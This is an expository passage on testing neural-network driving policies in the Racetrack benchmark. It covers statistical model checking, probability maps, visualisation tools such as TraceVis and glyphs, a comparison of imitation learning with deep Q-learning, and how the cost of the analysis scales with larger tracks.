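The case study compares the network with the optimum only at 50% slip, but this comparison is enough to show that the failure at 20% was avoidable. A driver on the 20% road can imitate the 50% road by randomly choosing the acceleration (0, 0) with probability 3/8 at each step. A chosen acceleration then takes effect with probability 0.8 · 5/8 = 0.5. The optimum at 20% is therefore at least as high as the optimum at 50% from every cell. According to Meerkamp, the optimum at 50% has a standard deviation of only about one percentage point across Barto-big. No cell has an optimum anywhere near 25%, so the network caused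 the poor results near the start line, and an engineer could have rejected it without a stress test.

In a small area near the start line, the network did slightly better on the more slippery road, where its probability of reaching the goal rose from below 25% to between 25% and 50%. Klauck attributes this to slips that carried the car out of an area where the network had learned to circle or stop. A slip cannot move a stationary car, so this explanation applies only to cells where the network starts moving. The result also shows that a network can pass a stress test for the wrong reason, because the extra noise may interrupt faulty behavior.

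For the rest of the track, the lack of training at 50% is a plausible cause of the additional failures, but the comparison does not prove it. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the network, because mcsta computes the best result possible when the slip probability is known to be 50%, and the network is not given that information. An engineer could make a fairer comparison by computing how often the policy that is optimal at 20% would reach the goal at 50%. If that policy also did badly, much of the drop would come from driving on a more slippery road than the policy was made for, but if it did well, the network's training would be the more likely cause.

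The colours limit how precisely anyone can read the results. On the goal maps, the colour boundaries are at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9, 0.97, 0.99 and 0.998, so two cells of the same colour can differ by almost 0.25 in the lower bands but by less than 0.01 in the band from 0.99 to 0.998. The improvement near the start line, from one colour to the next, could be a rise from 0.24 to 0.26 or from 0.05 to 0.45. On the crash maps, the boundaries at 0.002 and 0.01 are closer together than the error bound of 0.01, so an engineer cannot use the stated guarantee to rank cells in the safest bands.

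The cells that matter depend on how the car will be used. All the maps describe a car that starts at rest, but a car that sets out from the start line will pass most other cells at speed. Its values on the start line already include the risk of every later bend, so a low goal probability halfway round might be irrelevant. If the car may have to stop and set off again anywhere, the whole map matters. If the engineer also simulates moving starts, those results can be compared with mcsta's, since value iteration computes the optimum for those states too.

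### Relaxing the test or retraining the network

Gros and colleagues suggest that the engineer can either relax the stress test or reject the network and ask for retraining. They justify relaxing the test by noting that even a perfect driver does not always reach the goal at 50% slip. This is a good reason to drop a requirement that no driver could meet, such as a goal probability of 99.9% from every cell, but a weak one for approving this network, because a perfect driver fails in only about 1% of runs on average.

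A better reason to relax the test would be that the car will never meet such a slippery road. In that case, the engineer could repeat the analysis at 25%, 30% and 40% to find where the network's performance becomes unacceptable. This would require new simulations each time, but the network would not need retraining.

Meerkamp's results suggest that retraining could remove most of the failures. He trained networks of the same size at 50% slip and compared their goal probabilities with the optimum. The hard parts of Barto-big in the table are difficult cells that he selected, including the start line. The last two columns split his networks' failures into unavoidable and avoidable ones, in percentage points.

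| Starting cells | Optimum | Network trained at 50% slip | Unavoidable failures | Avoidable failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barto-small, all | 95.4% | 92.7% | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| Barto-big, all | 98.9% | 95.8% | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| Barto-big, hard parts | 97.1% | 90.3% | 2.9 | 6.8 |

The figures for Barto-big are averages over ten training runs with different random numbers. From each run, Meerkamp chose the network with the highest estimated probability of reaching the goal, then analysed it again with more simulations. This reduces the effect of lucky estimates on the choice.

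These networks differed from the one in the stress test in two ways besides the slip probability. Meerkamp added a penalty of 5 for every step in which a stationary car stayed where it was, which discourages one form of idling, and he selected networks by their goal probability instead of their return. Either change could account for part of the improvement, so training on a more slippery road may not be enough by itself. Still, the results show that a network of this size can come within about three percentage points of the optimum on average.

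Klauck suggests focusing retraining on the areas where the map shows poor results. Longer training or different starting positions could also help, but both can create new weak areas, so the engineer should test a retrained network at both slip probabilities. A network that has learned to drive carefully at 50% may be needlessly slow at 20%. The crash and goal probabilities would not reveal this, so the test would also need to measure the expected number of steps.

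A network can be compared with the optimum only if mcsta can store the whole state space. For larger models, modes can sample many strategies and keep the best one, but this gives a less reliable benchmark. If a network falls short of the sampled strategy by more than the estimation error, some of its failures are avoidable. A network that outperforms the sampled strategy may still be far from the optimum.

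## What the probability maps showed about training choices

The people who train a network must decide how long to train it and where each episode, or run of the game, should start. They usually judge these choices by the learning curve, which plots the average return against the number of training episodes. *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2022) examined both choices with probability maps and found serious weaknesses that did not appear in the curves.

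A learning curve has one value for the whole track at each stage of training. In Klauck's plot for Ring, that value is the mean return of the last 500 episodes. If 85% of episodes reach the goal with a return of 82.6 and the rest crash with a return of −45.7, as on the risky route in the previous section, the mean of 500 returns has a standard deviation of about 2 points. The highest point on a curve may therefore partly reflect luck.

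### Barto-big after 70,000 and 90,000 episodes

On Barto-big, the return was highest after 90,000 episodes and slightly lower after 70,000, so someone looking only at the return curve would choose the later network. The probability maps show that the extra 20,000 episodes raised the goal probability overall, but lowered it to below 0.25 in an area near the start of the track. This is the weak area from the acceptance test, and it developed late in training.

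An average can rise while performance in a small area collapses. The following table illustrates this with invented figures for a track with 400 free cells, 30 of which are in the weak area. From the weak area, a car needs 40 steps to reach the goal, and it idles if it fails. From anywhere else, it needs 20 steps, and if it fails, it crashes on the tenth step with a penalty of 50.

| Starting cells | Goal probability, earlier | Goal probability, later | Return, earlier | Return, later |
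|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak area (30) | 0.90 | 0.20 | 60.8 | 13.5 |
| Rest of the track (370) | 0.85 | 0.92 | 63.4 | 72.4 |
| All (400) | 0.854 | 0.866 | 63.2 | 67.9 |

The goal probability falls by 0.70 in the weak area, but that area contains only 7.5% of the cells, so a gain of 0.07 everywhere else slightly outweighs the loss. The average goal probability hardly changes, yet the average return rises by almost 5 points, because each success gained elsewhere replaces a crash and adds 82.6 + 45.7 = 128.3 points, while each success lost in the weak area is replaced by idling and subtracts only 67.6.

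Further training can make the policy worse in one region of the track because the network uses the same weights for every state. An update that corrects the outputs for one bend also shifts the outputs elsewhere, and even a small shift can change which of the nine accelerations has the largest output and is therefore chosen. If (0, 0) becomes the choice for a car at rest, the car will never move, and its goal probability drops to zero. This would fit Klauck's observation that the car stops or circles in the first half of Barto-big, but the study did not trace the collapse to particular updates.

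An engineer can act on the map without knowing what causes the weak area, for example by starting more training episodes there. Gros and colleagues have also automated this step. The engineer could also keep the network as it was after 70,000 episodes, which has a lower return but may be the better choice if every race begins near the weak area.

The comparison covers two stages of one training run, so it does not establish that long training is generally harmful. The engineer might also have found the problem with less computation by sorting the results of the training episodes by starting cell. On a track with 400 free cells, 20,000 episodes with random starting positions include about 50 from each cell. With 50 episodes, an estimate of a probability of 0.5 has a standard deviation of about 0.07, which is precise enough to notice that the probability has collapsed across a whole area. These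 estimates would be rough, because the network changes during those episodes and the training program mixes in random actions.

### Where training episodes start on Ring

On Ring, the group compared normal start, where the car begins episodes on the cells of the start line in turn, with random start, where it begins at rest anywhere on the track. Random start made learning faster and more robust, even though it looks like the harder task because the network must learn to drive from everywhere.

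The learning curves show part of the reason. Under random start, the car first reached the goal soon after training began, and the return then climbed steadily to a plateau. Under normal start, the car first reached the goal after about 17,000 episodes, and the return then rose abruptly. Until then, every reward was zero or a crash penalty, so the network could learn to avoid walls but had no data on where the goal was. Random start shortens this wait because some episodes begin close to the goal line, where even a poor policy may cross it by accident.

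After its abrupt rise, the normal-start curve showed no further problem, but the probability map showed that the network had not learned to drive in the top part of the track at all.

The group found the cause by examining the training. Ring has one route through the top of the map and one through the bottom, and the first successful episode happened to take the bottom route. That raised the outputs for actions along that route. Since the training program usually takes the action with the highest output, later episodes went the same way. Only random actions could still have led the car to the top, and it would probably have needed several suitable ones in a row. For example, if 5% of actions are random and the turn requires three particular accelerations in succession, the chance of making it is (0.05/9)³, or about one in six million.

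A car that always begins at the start line will take the bottom route, so its poor performance at the top may never cause a crash. That performance matters if the car might start at the top or if something might block the bottom route. The engineer also cannot assume that the bottom route is safer just because the car takes it, since the network learned too little about the top route. To check, the engineer could close each route in the model in turn and use mcsta to compute the highest goal probability on the other.

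The final returns under the two rules do not reveal which network drives better. As Klauck explains, random-start episodes are shorter on average, so discounting reduces their returns less. Consider a perfect driver who never crashes and needs 40 steps from the start line. Under normal start, the return is 100 · 0.99³⁹ ≈ 67.6 in every episode. If random starts are spread evenly over cells that are 1, 2, …, 40 steps from the goal, the same driver's average return is

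100 · (1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99³⁹) / 40 ≈ 82.8.

The 15-point difference comes entirely from the starting positions. A fair comparison requires testing both networks from the same cells, as the group did for the probability maps.

For a network that must handle the whole track, the map of the normal-start network suggests a clear remedy, which is to start training episodes in the top part too. However, the low goal probabilities there could also come from a difficult bend, in which case extra episodes might help much less. Random starts also don't guarantee safe driving, since the Ring network in the acceptance test was trained with them and still crashed often.

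### TraceVis and the individual runs

A probability map reduces thousands of runs to one number per cell. It shows where unsuccessful runs begin but not where they end, and it covers only cars that start at rest. Researchers in Saarbrücken and Dresden developed a three-dimensional viewer to fill these gaps and published its source code and a demonstration video as *TraceVis* (2020).

According to the *TraceVis* project page, the developers used the Modest Toolset to generate runs for each combination of starting position and velocity. The user selects a starting velocity, and the program shows each cell's crash probability by colour and height. An engineer can see, for example, that a cell is safe for a car at rest but dangerous for one that arrives at three cells per step.

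The program also draws boxes on the walls and borders of the track. The height of each box represents the probability that the car crashes there from the selected start. If 60 cells before a bend each have a crash probability of 0.2, a probability map shows a large, moderately dangerous area. If the boxes then show that nearly all the crashes happen at one corner, the engineer knows which manoeuvre to examine.

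TraceVis can also draw the runs from a single starting position and velocity. Slips make these runs differ, and they would be unreadable if drawn on top of one another, so the program can stack them in sorted order, group them by the cell where they end, or combine them into arrows whose height shows how often the car takes each path. Crashed runs appear in orange and red, and successful ones in blue. Another view uses height to show how long each path takes. On Ring, an engineer could use the combined view to check which route the car takes from the start line, which a probability map does not show.

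The project page demonstrates these functions with pictures and the video but mentions no user study.

### Comparing several networks by their outputs

TraceVis displays the consequences of a network's decisions. To show how close the decisions themselves were, Groß, Klauck and colleagues, in *Glyph-Based Visual Analysis of Q-Learning Based Action Policy Ensembles on Racetrack*, extended it in 2022 with views of the network's nine outputs. A glyph is a small symbol whose shape and colour represent data. The tool offers three types:

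- Chosen Action is a drop that points in the direction of the selected acceleration, or a black circle if the network selects (0, 0).
- Directional Aggregation is a drop that combines all nine outputs into one direction.
- The Q-Glyph has a ring in the centre for (0, 0) and eight spikes around it for the other accelerations. A spike points outwards for a positive output and inwards for a negative one, and its length represents the size of the output.

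To calculate the combined direction, the tool divides each output by 100 and limits the result to the range from −1 to 1. If ωᵢ is the result for acceleration aᵢ, the direction is

d = (ω₁a₁ + … + ω₉a₉) / 9.

A long drop means the outputs clearly favour one side. A short drop is harder to interpret. If accelerating left and right have equally high outputs and all the others are zero, the two cancel out and d is zero. But d is also zero if all nine outputs are equal, so the user needs the Q-Glyph to tell these cases apart.

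The limits are necessary because some outputs fell below −1,500, although rewards in this study ranged only from −100 to 100. Each output is supposed to estimate a return, but no return could be that low. The glyphs therefore show the network's predictions, which may be far from what would happen on the track.

The views are fast because the tool evaluates each network once per state instead of simulating thousands of runs. On a desktop computer, it evaluated ten networks on all 233 free cells of Barto-small, at 25 velocities each, in about a quarter of a second. Without these simulations, the views provide no probability of success or error bound. An engineer could use the glyphs to find suspicious states quickly, then use modes to estimate the probability of reaching the goal from those states.

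The tool can also stack the glyphs of several networks above the same cell. Groß and colleagues used this to compare two stages of training on Maze, a larger track with dead ends. In several positions near the bottom of the map, the network after 70% of the training episodes steered a stationary car towards the goal, while the final network left it standing. The Q-Glyphs showed that the outputs in these undecided regions had changed only slightly. This supports the idea that a small shift in the outputs late in training can ruin a network's performance in a region, as may have happened on Barto-big. The researchers concluded that the earlier network was the better choice.

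On another track, River, a network showed a bias from early training like the one on Ring. River has several goal lines, and the researchers trained networks with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training. With one seed, the car first found the goal at the upper left, and the trained network then drove there even from positions closer to another goal. With another seed, the network generally drove to the nearest goal but stood still in some positions. Random seeds can therefore affect which weaknesses a network develops.

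The researchers also compared discount factors on Maze. A network with γ = 0.65 learned to reach the goal only from cells in two columns of the map, and values below 0.95 or above 0.99 led to poor driving in most regions. Low values fail because they make distant rewards too small. With γ = 0.65, a reward of 100 that is 20 steps away counts for about 0.02, which an error in the network's outputs can easily exceed. With γ = 0.99, it counts for about 82. The poor results above 0.99 are consistent with Meerkamp's finding that networks collapsed when he trained them without a discount.

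### What users could do with the tools

Groß and colleagues tested the glyph-based tool with 20 people who already knew about MDPs and neural network training. The participants chose the correct answers 84% of the time when they judged single networks and looked for their weak regions. They also compared stages of training to find regions where a network had become worse. They correctly identified 80% of these regions from a list of candidates, and 95% of their answers were correct when they searched for the regions themselves.

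For the discount factor, 43% of participants chose 0.95 and 38% chose 0.99, and the researchers considered both good options. Participants rated the tool well overall but had difficulty reading stacked glyphs. More than half preferred the simplest glyph, Chosen Action, while 30%, mostly the more experienced users, preferred the Q-Glyph. The study had no control group, so it does not show whether participants would have done worse with ordinary probability maps.

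*Visual Analysis of Action Policy Behavior* (Gros, Groß and colleagues, 2025) reports a later controlled experiment with a new tool for a version of Racetrack that includes traffic. The researchers divided 68 students into two equal groups. One group used the full tool, which highlights situations where a crash is about to happen unless a vehicle changes its velocity. The other saw only the simulated runs, with slips and similar disturbances marked.

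In the first part, the students classified situations that the researchers had selected, for example by whether the car could have avoided an accident. The group with the full tool gave more correct answers overall, but the difference was not statistically significant for any question. In the second part, the students had 30 minutes to find an example of each type of situation themselves. The group with the full tool gave about 15% more correct answers and explained more of them correctly, and both differences were significant at the 99% level.

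The experiment is good evidence that highlighting critical situations helps people search through many runs. It is only indirect evidence for TraceVis and the glyphs, because the new tool shows neither crash probabilities nor network outputs. Also, the participants were students, while the researchers designed the tool for experts who decide whether a network is fit for use.

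## Reinforcement learning compared with imitation learning

The networks in the previous sections learned to drive by trial and error. On a small map, a planning program can calculate the fastest way to the goal from any state, so a network could instead learn by copying that program, which is called imitation learning. In 2020, Gros and colleagues compared the two approaches on Racetrack and found that the networks trained by imitation crashed far more often on a slippery road, even though they had learned from optimal decisions.

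### Passive imitation and DAgger

The simplest method is passive imitation, which treats driving as an ordinary labelling task. In the Racetrack study, it worked as follows:

1. Choose a position and a velocity.
2. Use an expert program to find the best acceleration in that state.
3. Store this acceleration as a label, together with the 15 numbers that describe the state to the network.
4. Repeat until the data set has about 100,000 entries.
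5. Go through the data up to 20 times, adjusting the weights to reduce the squared difference between the network's outputs and the labels.

The expert was a version of A*, a standard search algorithm for finding shortest paths. Every step counted equally, so the expert chose accelerations that reach the goal in the fewest steps. It apparently planned as if every acceleration would take effect, since the study defines optimal actions only for a road without slipping.

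Passive imitation has a well-known weakness, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, express as a bound. Suppose a task lasts T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the imitator disagrees with the expert with probability ε in the states that the expert visits. Then

expected cost of the imitator ≤ expected cost of the expert + T²ε.

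The imitator can make its first mistake at any of T steps, with a probability of about ε at each. After that mistake, it may be in a state unlike any in its training data, and in the worst case it incurs the full cost at every remaining step. With an error rate of 1% and 20 steps, the extra cost could be as high as 4 out of a possible 20. Doubling the number of steps would quadruple this bound.

Real steering and braking are continuous, which can make the problem worse. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that an imitator's error while driving can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. The result covers smooth, deterministic imitators, except when the expert data is sufficiently spread out. It does not apply directly to Racetrack, which has only nine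 actions.

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, to give the learner labels for the states that it reaches itself:

1. Train a first network on the expert's data.
2. Let this network drive, and record the states it visits.
3. Use the expert to find the right action in each of these states.
4. Add the new labels to all the earlier data.
5. Train a new network on the enlarged data set, and return to step 2.
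6. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the network that performs best in a validation test.

If the network tends to drift towards a wall, the next data set will include the actions the expert takes to recover. In step 2, the expert may also do some of the driving, which keeps a poor early network from filling the data with irrelevant states. The Racetrack study did not use this option.

For DAgger, the extra cost over T steps is at most about uTε, where ε is the error rate in the learner's own states and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Suppose that a crash has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, so the expected total cost is the crash probability. If a wrong action can make a crash inevitable, u is close to 1, and a learner that errs 1% of the time over 20 steps could crash up to 20 percentage points more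 often than the expert. If the expert can always limit the added risk from a mistake to 5 percentage points, the bound falls to 1 percentage point. The guarantee is therefore much weaker when the expert teaches a route on which one mistake can make a crash inevitable.

### How the study compared the drivers

Gros and colleagues prepared six data sets for imitation learning. Three consisted of separate states with random positions and velocities. When a state had several optimal actions, the first data set stored one of them, the second stored all of them, and the third left the state out. The other three data sets contained every state along optimal drives to the goal. The drives began at rest on the start line in one data set, at rest on a random cell in another, and at a random velocity on a random cell in the third.

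The group trained five kinds of driver:

- Two linear classifiers, logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis, learned from each data set, which gave 12 drivers.
- Passive networks also learned from each data set. The group saved the network after each of 20 passes through the data, which gave 120 drivers.
- DAgger networks began with training on one of the data sets and then received another 100,000 labels in 20 rounds. Saving every round again gave 120 drivers.
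- Deep Q-learning used no expert. The group trained it with normal or random start, and with or without slipping. In each case, it saved the weights with the highest average return over 100 episodes as well as the final weights, which gave eight drivers.

All the networks had the small design described in the first section. According to the paper, deep Q-learning training was limited to 100,000 episodes, with up to 100,000 steps stored for learning.

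The six test settings combined three kinds of start with two road surfaces, which had slip probabilities of 0 and 10%. The car started at rest on the start line, at rest on a random cell, or at a random velocity on a random cell. In each setting, the group simulated 10,000 runs per driver, with a limit of 1,000 steps per run. It used its own Python program for these simulations, without the Modest Toolset, and stated no error bound.

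The Okamoto bound from the second section can supply an error margin for each success rate. For 10,000 runs and a 5% chance of error, it gives ε = √(ln 40 / 20,000) ≈ 0.0136, so each rate is accurate to within about 1.4 percentage points with 95% confidence. All drivers started from the same state in each run, so none had an easier set of starts.

### Success over whole runs

*Tracking the Race*, Gros's (2021) master's thesis on the same experiments, gives the exact success rates for the best configuration of each method. The table shows them as percentages of runs that reached the goal.

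| Start and road | Deep Q-learning | DAgger | Passive network | Logistic regression | Linear discriminant analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start line, no slipping | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Start line, 10% slip | 99.3 | 64.2 | 47.6 | 51.2 | 40.2 |
| Random cell at rest, no slipping | 100 | 92.4 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 24.3 |
| Random cell at rest, 10% slip | 99.3 | 76.7 | 47.8 | 46.0 | 22.9 |
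| Random cell and velocity, no slipping | 65.1 | 60.0 | 43.0 | 38.0 | 16.0 |
| Random cell and velocity, 10% slip | 60.1 | 45.0 | 33.8 | 31.5 | 15.6 |

When the road was not slippery, every driver reached the goal from the start line. On a slippery road, the deep Q-learning network reached it more than 1.5 times as often as the DAgger network and about twice as often as the passive network. These differences are far larger than the error bound. Almost no run reached the step limit, so practically every failure was a crash.

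The last two rows are harder to interpret because a car that starts at a random velocity may already be heading for an unavoidable crash. The study does not report how often this happened, so a success rate of 65% could be close to the best possible. The exact model checker mcsta could settle this, as it did for the stress test in the third section.

Deep Q-learning was safer but slower, taking more steps in successful runs than any other method, including the linear classifiers. In most settings, part of this difference may come from leaving out the crashes, because a driver that succeeds mainly from cells close to the goal will have a low average step count even if it drives no faster than the others. The comparison is fair when drivers begin at the start line and the car cannot slip, because every driver finished every run in that setting. In the study's plotted example from that setting,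 deep Q-learning strayed furthest from the shortest route.

### Accuracy on single choices

The group also tested individual decisions on a road without slipping. It called an action optimal if it led to the goal in the fewest steps, fatal if it made a crash unavoidable, and secure if it was neither. The passive network performed best by this measure.

The following table uses the results for random cells at rest. The fourth column is a simple calculation of how often a driver would crash in a 15-step run if each choice were fatal with the probability in the third column.

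| Driver | Optimal choices | Fatal choices | Predicted crashes | Actual crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-learning | 70.6% | 1.35% | 18% | 0% |
| DAgger | 84.9% | 5.85% | 60% | 7.6% |
| Passive network | 95.7% | 0.65% | 9% | 42.9% |

The passive network crashed more than four times as often as its individual choices would imply, while the other two crashed far less often than theirs would imply. One would expect this if the passive network's errors lead it into states where it chooses badly, while the other two make most of their fatal choices in states they rarely visit.

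The clearest evidence comes from deep Q-learning, which won all 10,000 no-slip runs from random cells and so cannot have chosen a fatal action in any of them. Its fatal choices in the other test must come from states that those runs did not reach, unless the two tests used different networks. The study does not say exactly how it selected the states for that other test.

Comparing the passive network with logistic regression also shows that the more accurate policy is not always the safer one. On the start line, the network chose an optimal action in 98.9% of cases and logistic regression in 96.2%. Yet when the road was slippery, logistic regression reached the goal slightly more often and crashed less.

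One sentence in the thesis describes fatal choices as very frequent for passive imitation, but the thesis's own figures show more of them for DAgger and deep Q-learning than for passive imitation, as the paper reports.

### Why the imitators crashed

Gros and colleagues attribute the result to the route that the expert teaches. The fastest way round a track passes close to walls at high speed. This works for a driver that makes every decision correctly, but a network that copies the expert will sometimes make small errors, which can be fatal near a wall. They think a network trained with deep Q-learning learns to avoid states where it might make a fatal choice, even if those states would bring it to the goal sooner.

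Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, had described a similar danger. They imagine a short road between two cliffs and a longer, safe road to the same place. An expert may take the short road without difficulty, but every available learner would eventually fall off it. They also note that DAgger treats every disagreement with the expert as equally bad, whether it adds one step to the trip or sends the car over the cliff.

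Ross and Bagnell's alternative, AggreVaTe, accounts for how serious each mistake is. The learner drives until a random moment and tries an action, and then the expert completes the run. The program records the cost of the rest of the run and trains the learner to choose actions with low costs. On Racetrack, this would teach a learner that some mistakes lead to a crash and others only waste a step. But Ross and Bagnell acknowledge that AggreVaTe could still fail on the road between the cliffs, because the recorded costs assume that a skilled expert will finish the run.

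Another explanation for the Racetrack result is that the expert ignored slipping. Suppose a fast route takes 14 steps but has a 10% risk of a crash on the seventh, because a single slip there sends the car into a wall. A safe route takes 16 steps. The A* expert always picks the fast route. Under the reward for deep Q-learning, with a crash penalty of 50, the safe route has a return of 100 · 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 86.0, while the expected return of the fast route is

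0.9 · 100 · 0.99¹³ − 0.1 · 50 · 0.99⁶ ≈ 74.3.

Reinforcement learning on the slippery road therefore provides an incentive to take the safe route, and the same reward would justify a crash risk of only about 1.3% to save the two steps. Imitation learning provides no such incentive because its labels contain no information about slips. The methods' objectives are only approximately the same, although Gros and colleagues describe them as the same, and the difference matters on a slippery road.

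In both explanations, the route is too risky. They differ on whether the network's errors or the road's slips then cause the crashes, and the results suggest a different answer for each imitator. Starting at rest from random cells, the passive network crashed in 42.9% of runs without slipping and 52.2% with it, so most of its crashes need no slip. DAgger crashed in 7.6% of runs without slipping but 23.3% with it, so slips contributed to most of its crashes.

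A later experiment in the thesis helps estimate how much deep Q-learning gained from training on a slippery road. Gros trained one network in each of the four combinations of start and road on Barto-small, then tested all four from the start line on a slippery road.

| Training | Success from the start line with 10% slip |
|---|---|
| Start line, with slipping | 99.1% |
| Random cells, with slipping | 89.2% |
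| Random cells, no slipping | 81.7% |
| Start line, no slipping | 80.9% |

The best deep Q-learning network in the main comparison beat DAgger by 35 points in this setting. A network trained from the start line without slipping would have beaten DAgger by only about 17, so roughly half of the advantage seems to come from experience of slipping during training, which the expert's labels could not provide. This estimate is rough because each result comes from a single network, and the two networks trained with slipping differ by ten points.

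The remaining 17 points need another explanation. Without slipping, the fastest route earns the highest return, so the ideal policy is the same for deep Q-learning and the expert. Crashes during training may lower the network's outputs for all states near walls, including some that a perfect driver could pass through safely. The network would then stay away from walls because its estimates are imprecise. This would fit the paper's explanation, but the study did not examine how the outputs change near walls.

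The thesis shows that the reward affects how riskily the network drives. When Gros reduced the crash penalty, the networks generally took fewer steps to the goal, and he concluded that they had become riskier. He trained six networks with different random seeds for each penalty, so this finding is less likely to be due to chance than the results of the comparison between the four training modes.

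### Differences in data and selection

Deep Q-learning may also have had more experience to learn from. If an average episode lasts 15 steps, its 100,000 episodes contain 1.5 million steps. Passive imitation used 100,000 labels, and DAgger used about 200,000. The study does not report whether the imitation-trained policies would have improved with ten times as many labels.

It is unclear, however, whether training took 100,000 episodes. The training curves in the thesis end at 10,000, and Gros later gives this as the usual number for these networks. The share of random actions, which fell by 0.1% after each episode, also reached its minimum after about 9,200 episodes. With 10,000 episodes of 15 steps, deep Q-learning would have used about 150,000 steps, fewer than the number of labels DAgger received. The two kinds of data are also hard to compare, because a label contains the right answer,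 while a typical step has a reward of 0.

The study reports only the best configuration of each method, so the success rates may be too high by chance. But the group chose from 120 DAgger networks and only eight deep Q-learning networks, so this bias should have favoured DAgger. The bias is also small, because with 10,000 runs the standard deviation of a success rate is at most 0.5 points, and the highest-scoring of 120 equally good networks would typically exceed its true rate by less than 1.5 points.

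Comparing the best networks creates a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use the methods, because an engineer who trains one network of each kind may see a different gap between them. The study does not name the data set or training mode behind each result, or show how much the success rate varies between random seeds. This variation could be large. When Gros trained deep Q-learning from the start line with six seeds, the car first reached the goal after 825 to 3,282 episodes, depending on the seed. The results also appear to come from a single map, Barto-small, and wider or narrower bends could change how dangerous the fastest route is.

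### Experts that account for chance

An expert that takes random outcomes into account could remove one of the main differences between the methods. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* tests such experts, but on Frozen Lake and Pac-Man instead of Racetrack.

For Frozen Lake, the researchers used Storm, an exact probabilistic model checker, to compute the policy with the highest probability of reaching the target, breaking ties by choosing the policy with the fewest expected steps. They compared this expert with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible futures from the current state and picks the action with the best estimated result. They trained one network to imitate each expert, then tested both experts and both networks on 1,000 random maps, with 100 games on each map.

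| Expert | Games won by the expert | Games won by its imitator |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model checking | 93% | 81% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 77% | 69% |

The network that copied the exact expert won more games than Monte Carlo tree search itself. However, its win rate was still 12 points below its own expert's, so maximising the goal probability does not make an expert easy to copy. The experiment also does not isolate the problem with the Racetrack expert, because both Frozen Lake experts accounted for slipping, although the exact one did so more accurately.

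The networks in this work learned a score for every action instead of a single label. The score can be the expected reward or the probability of staying safe, so, unlike labels from A*, the training data can show how bad each mistake would be.

The researchers also developed sharp DAgger, a version of DAgger that compares the network's scores with the expert's in every state the network visits and adds the state to the data only if the difference exceeds a threshold. They used statistical model checking to measure the network's performance over whole games and decide when to stop. For Pac-Man, the expert was a tree search that won 87% of games. After five rounds of sharp DAgger, the network won 64%, while a network trained on the same number of random states won 15%.

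This gap is much larger than the one between DAgger and passive imitation on Racetrack. The Pac-Man map has about 10¹⁶ states, so a random sample is likely to miss many of the situations that decide a game. On Barto-small, 100,000 random states cover a far larger share of the states a driver will meet. The researchers did not train a reinforcement learner on Pac-Man or Frozen Lake, so the results on those games cannot show whether imitation could match reinforcement learning.

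Research on robots suggests making the expert easier to imitate. *Learning from an Imitable Teacher* (2026) describes a teacher that always grasped a peg exactly where it planned to. Its student grasped a few millimetres off and then missed the slot. The researchers revised the teacher to vary its grasp by up to 6 mm and show how to recover from misalignment. A similar expert on Racetrack could keep more distance from walls than a perfect driver needs, so a network imitating it could make small errors without crashing.

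### Experiments that could decide between the explanations

The simplest test, which requires no training, would be to let the A* expert drive on the slippery road, replanning after every step, and count how often it crashes. If the expert reached the goal from the start line in only about 65% of runs, DAgger, at 64.2%, would be nearly as good as its teacher, and the expert's disregard for slipping would explain most of the gap. If the expert succeeded in 99% of runs, DAgger's own errors would be the cause.

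A second test would replace the expert with the policy that has the highest probability of reaching the goal at 10% slip. Value iteration can find this policy on a map as small as Barto-small. If several policies tie, the expert should be the one with the fewest expected steps, as on Frozen Lake. The group could then train new DAgger networks with this expert and repeat the comparison with several random seeds.

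If the new DAgger networks matched deep Q-learning, the old expert would have been the main problem. A remaining gap would be harder to interpret, because the new expert and deep Q-learning would still have different objectives. The group could remove this difference by using value iteration to compute an expert that maximises the same discounted return as deep Q-learning, with the same rewards and slip probability. Both methods would then have the same optimal policy. If the DAgger networks still crashed much more often with a comparable amount of data, the cause would have to be the way DAgger learns.

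## What the analysis costs as tracks and networks change

The probability maps in the earlier sections took many simulation runs for each cell, on tracks with fewer than a thousand cells. The total time for a map is roughly

start cells × runs per cell × steps per run × time per step.

A larger track has more start cells, and each run on it takes more steps. The number of runs per cell depends on how often the network succeeds, and the time per step includes one call to the network. In their 2022 journal paper, Gros and colleagues measured how the analysis time changes with the size of the track and the quality of the network.

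### Refining Barto-big

The group enlarged Barto-big by replacing every cell with a square of N × N cells, for N from 1 to 5. The track keeps its shape, but the car has farther to drive and can still change its velocity by only one cell per step in each direction. The largest version measures 150 by 165 cells. For each N, the group trained five networks with similar returns, because large differences in driving quality would have hidden the effect of size. They analysed each network from every cell of the track, with the usual error bound of 0.01 and error probability of 0.05.

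The whole study took 158,377 processing hours on five virtual machines with eight virtual processors each. If each processing hour is one hour on one virtual processor, the total is equivalent to running all 40 processors for about 165 days.

The model has millions of states at N = 1 and almost 150 million at N = 5. Refining the track adds both positions and velocities, because a car on a longer straight can reach higher speeds. Despite this growth, the number of runs per start cell barely increased, and it varied more among the five networks for a given size than between sizes. The time per start cell grew linearly with the size of the map, mainly because each run took longer.

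The number of runs stayed stable, as expected from the formulas in the second section, which do not depend on the number of states. The experiment also provides evidence that the time per run stays manageable.

The total time for a map grows much faster than the time per cell. At N = 5, the map has 25 times as many cells as at N = 1. The whole map therefore takes 125 times as long if the time per cell grows in proportion to N, and 625 times as long if it grows in proportion to the number of cells. Gros and colleagues point out that the work is easy to spread over many processors because each cell is a separate task. An analyst could also simulate only one cell from each N × N square, which would keep the number of simulated cells and the level of detail the same as in the original map.

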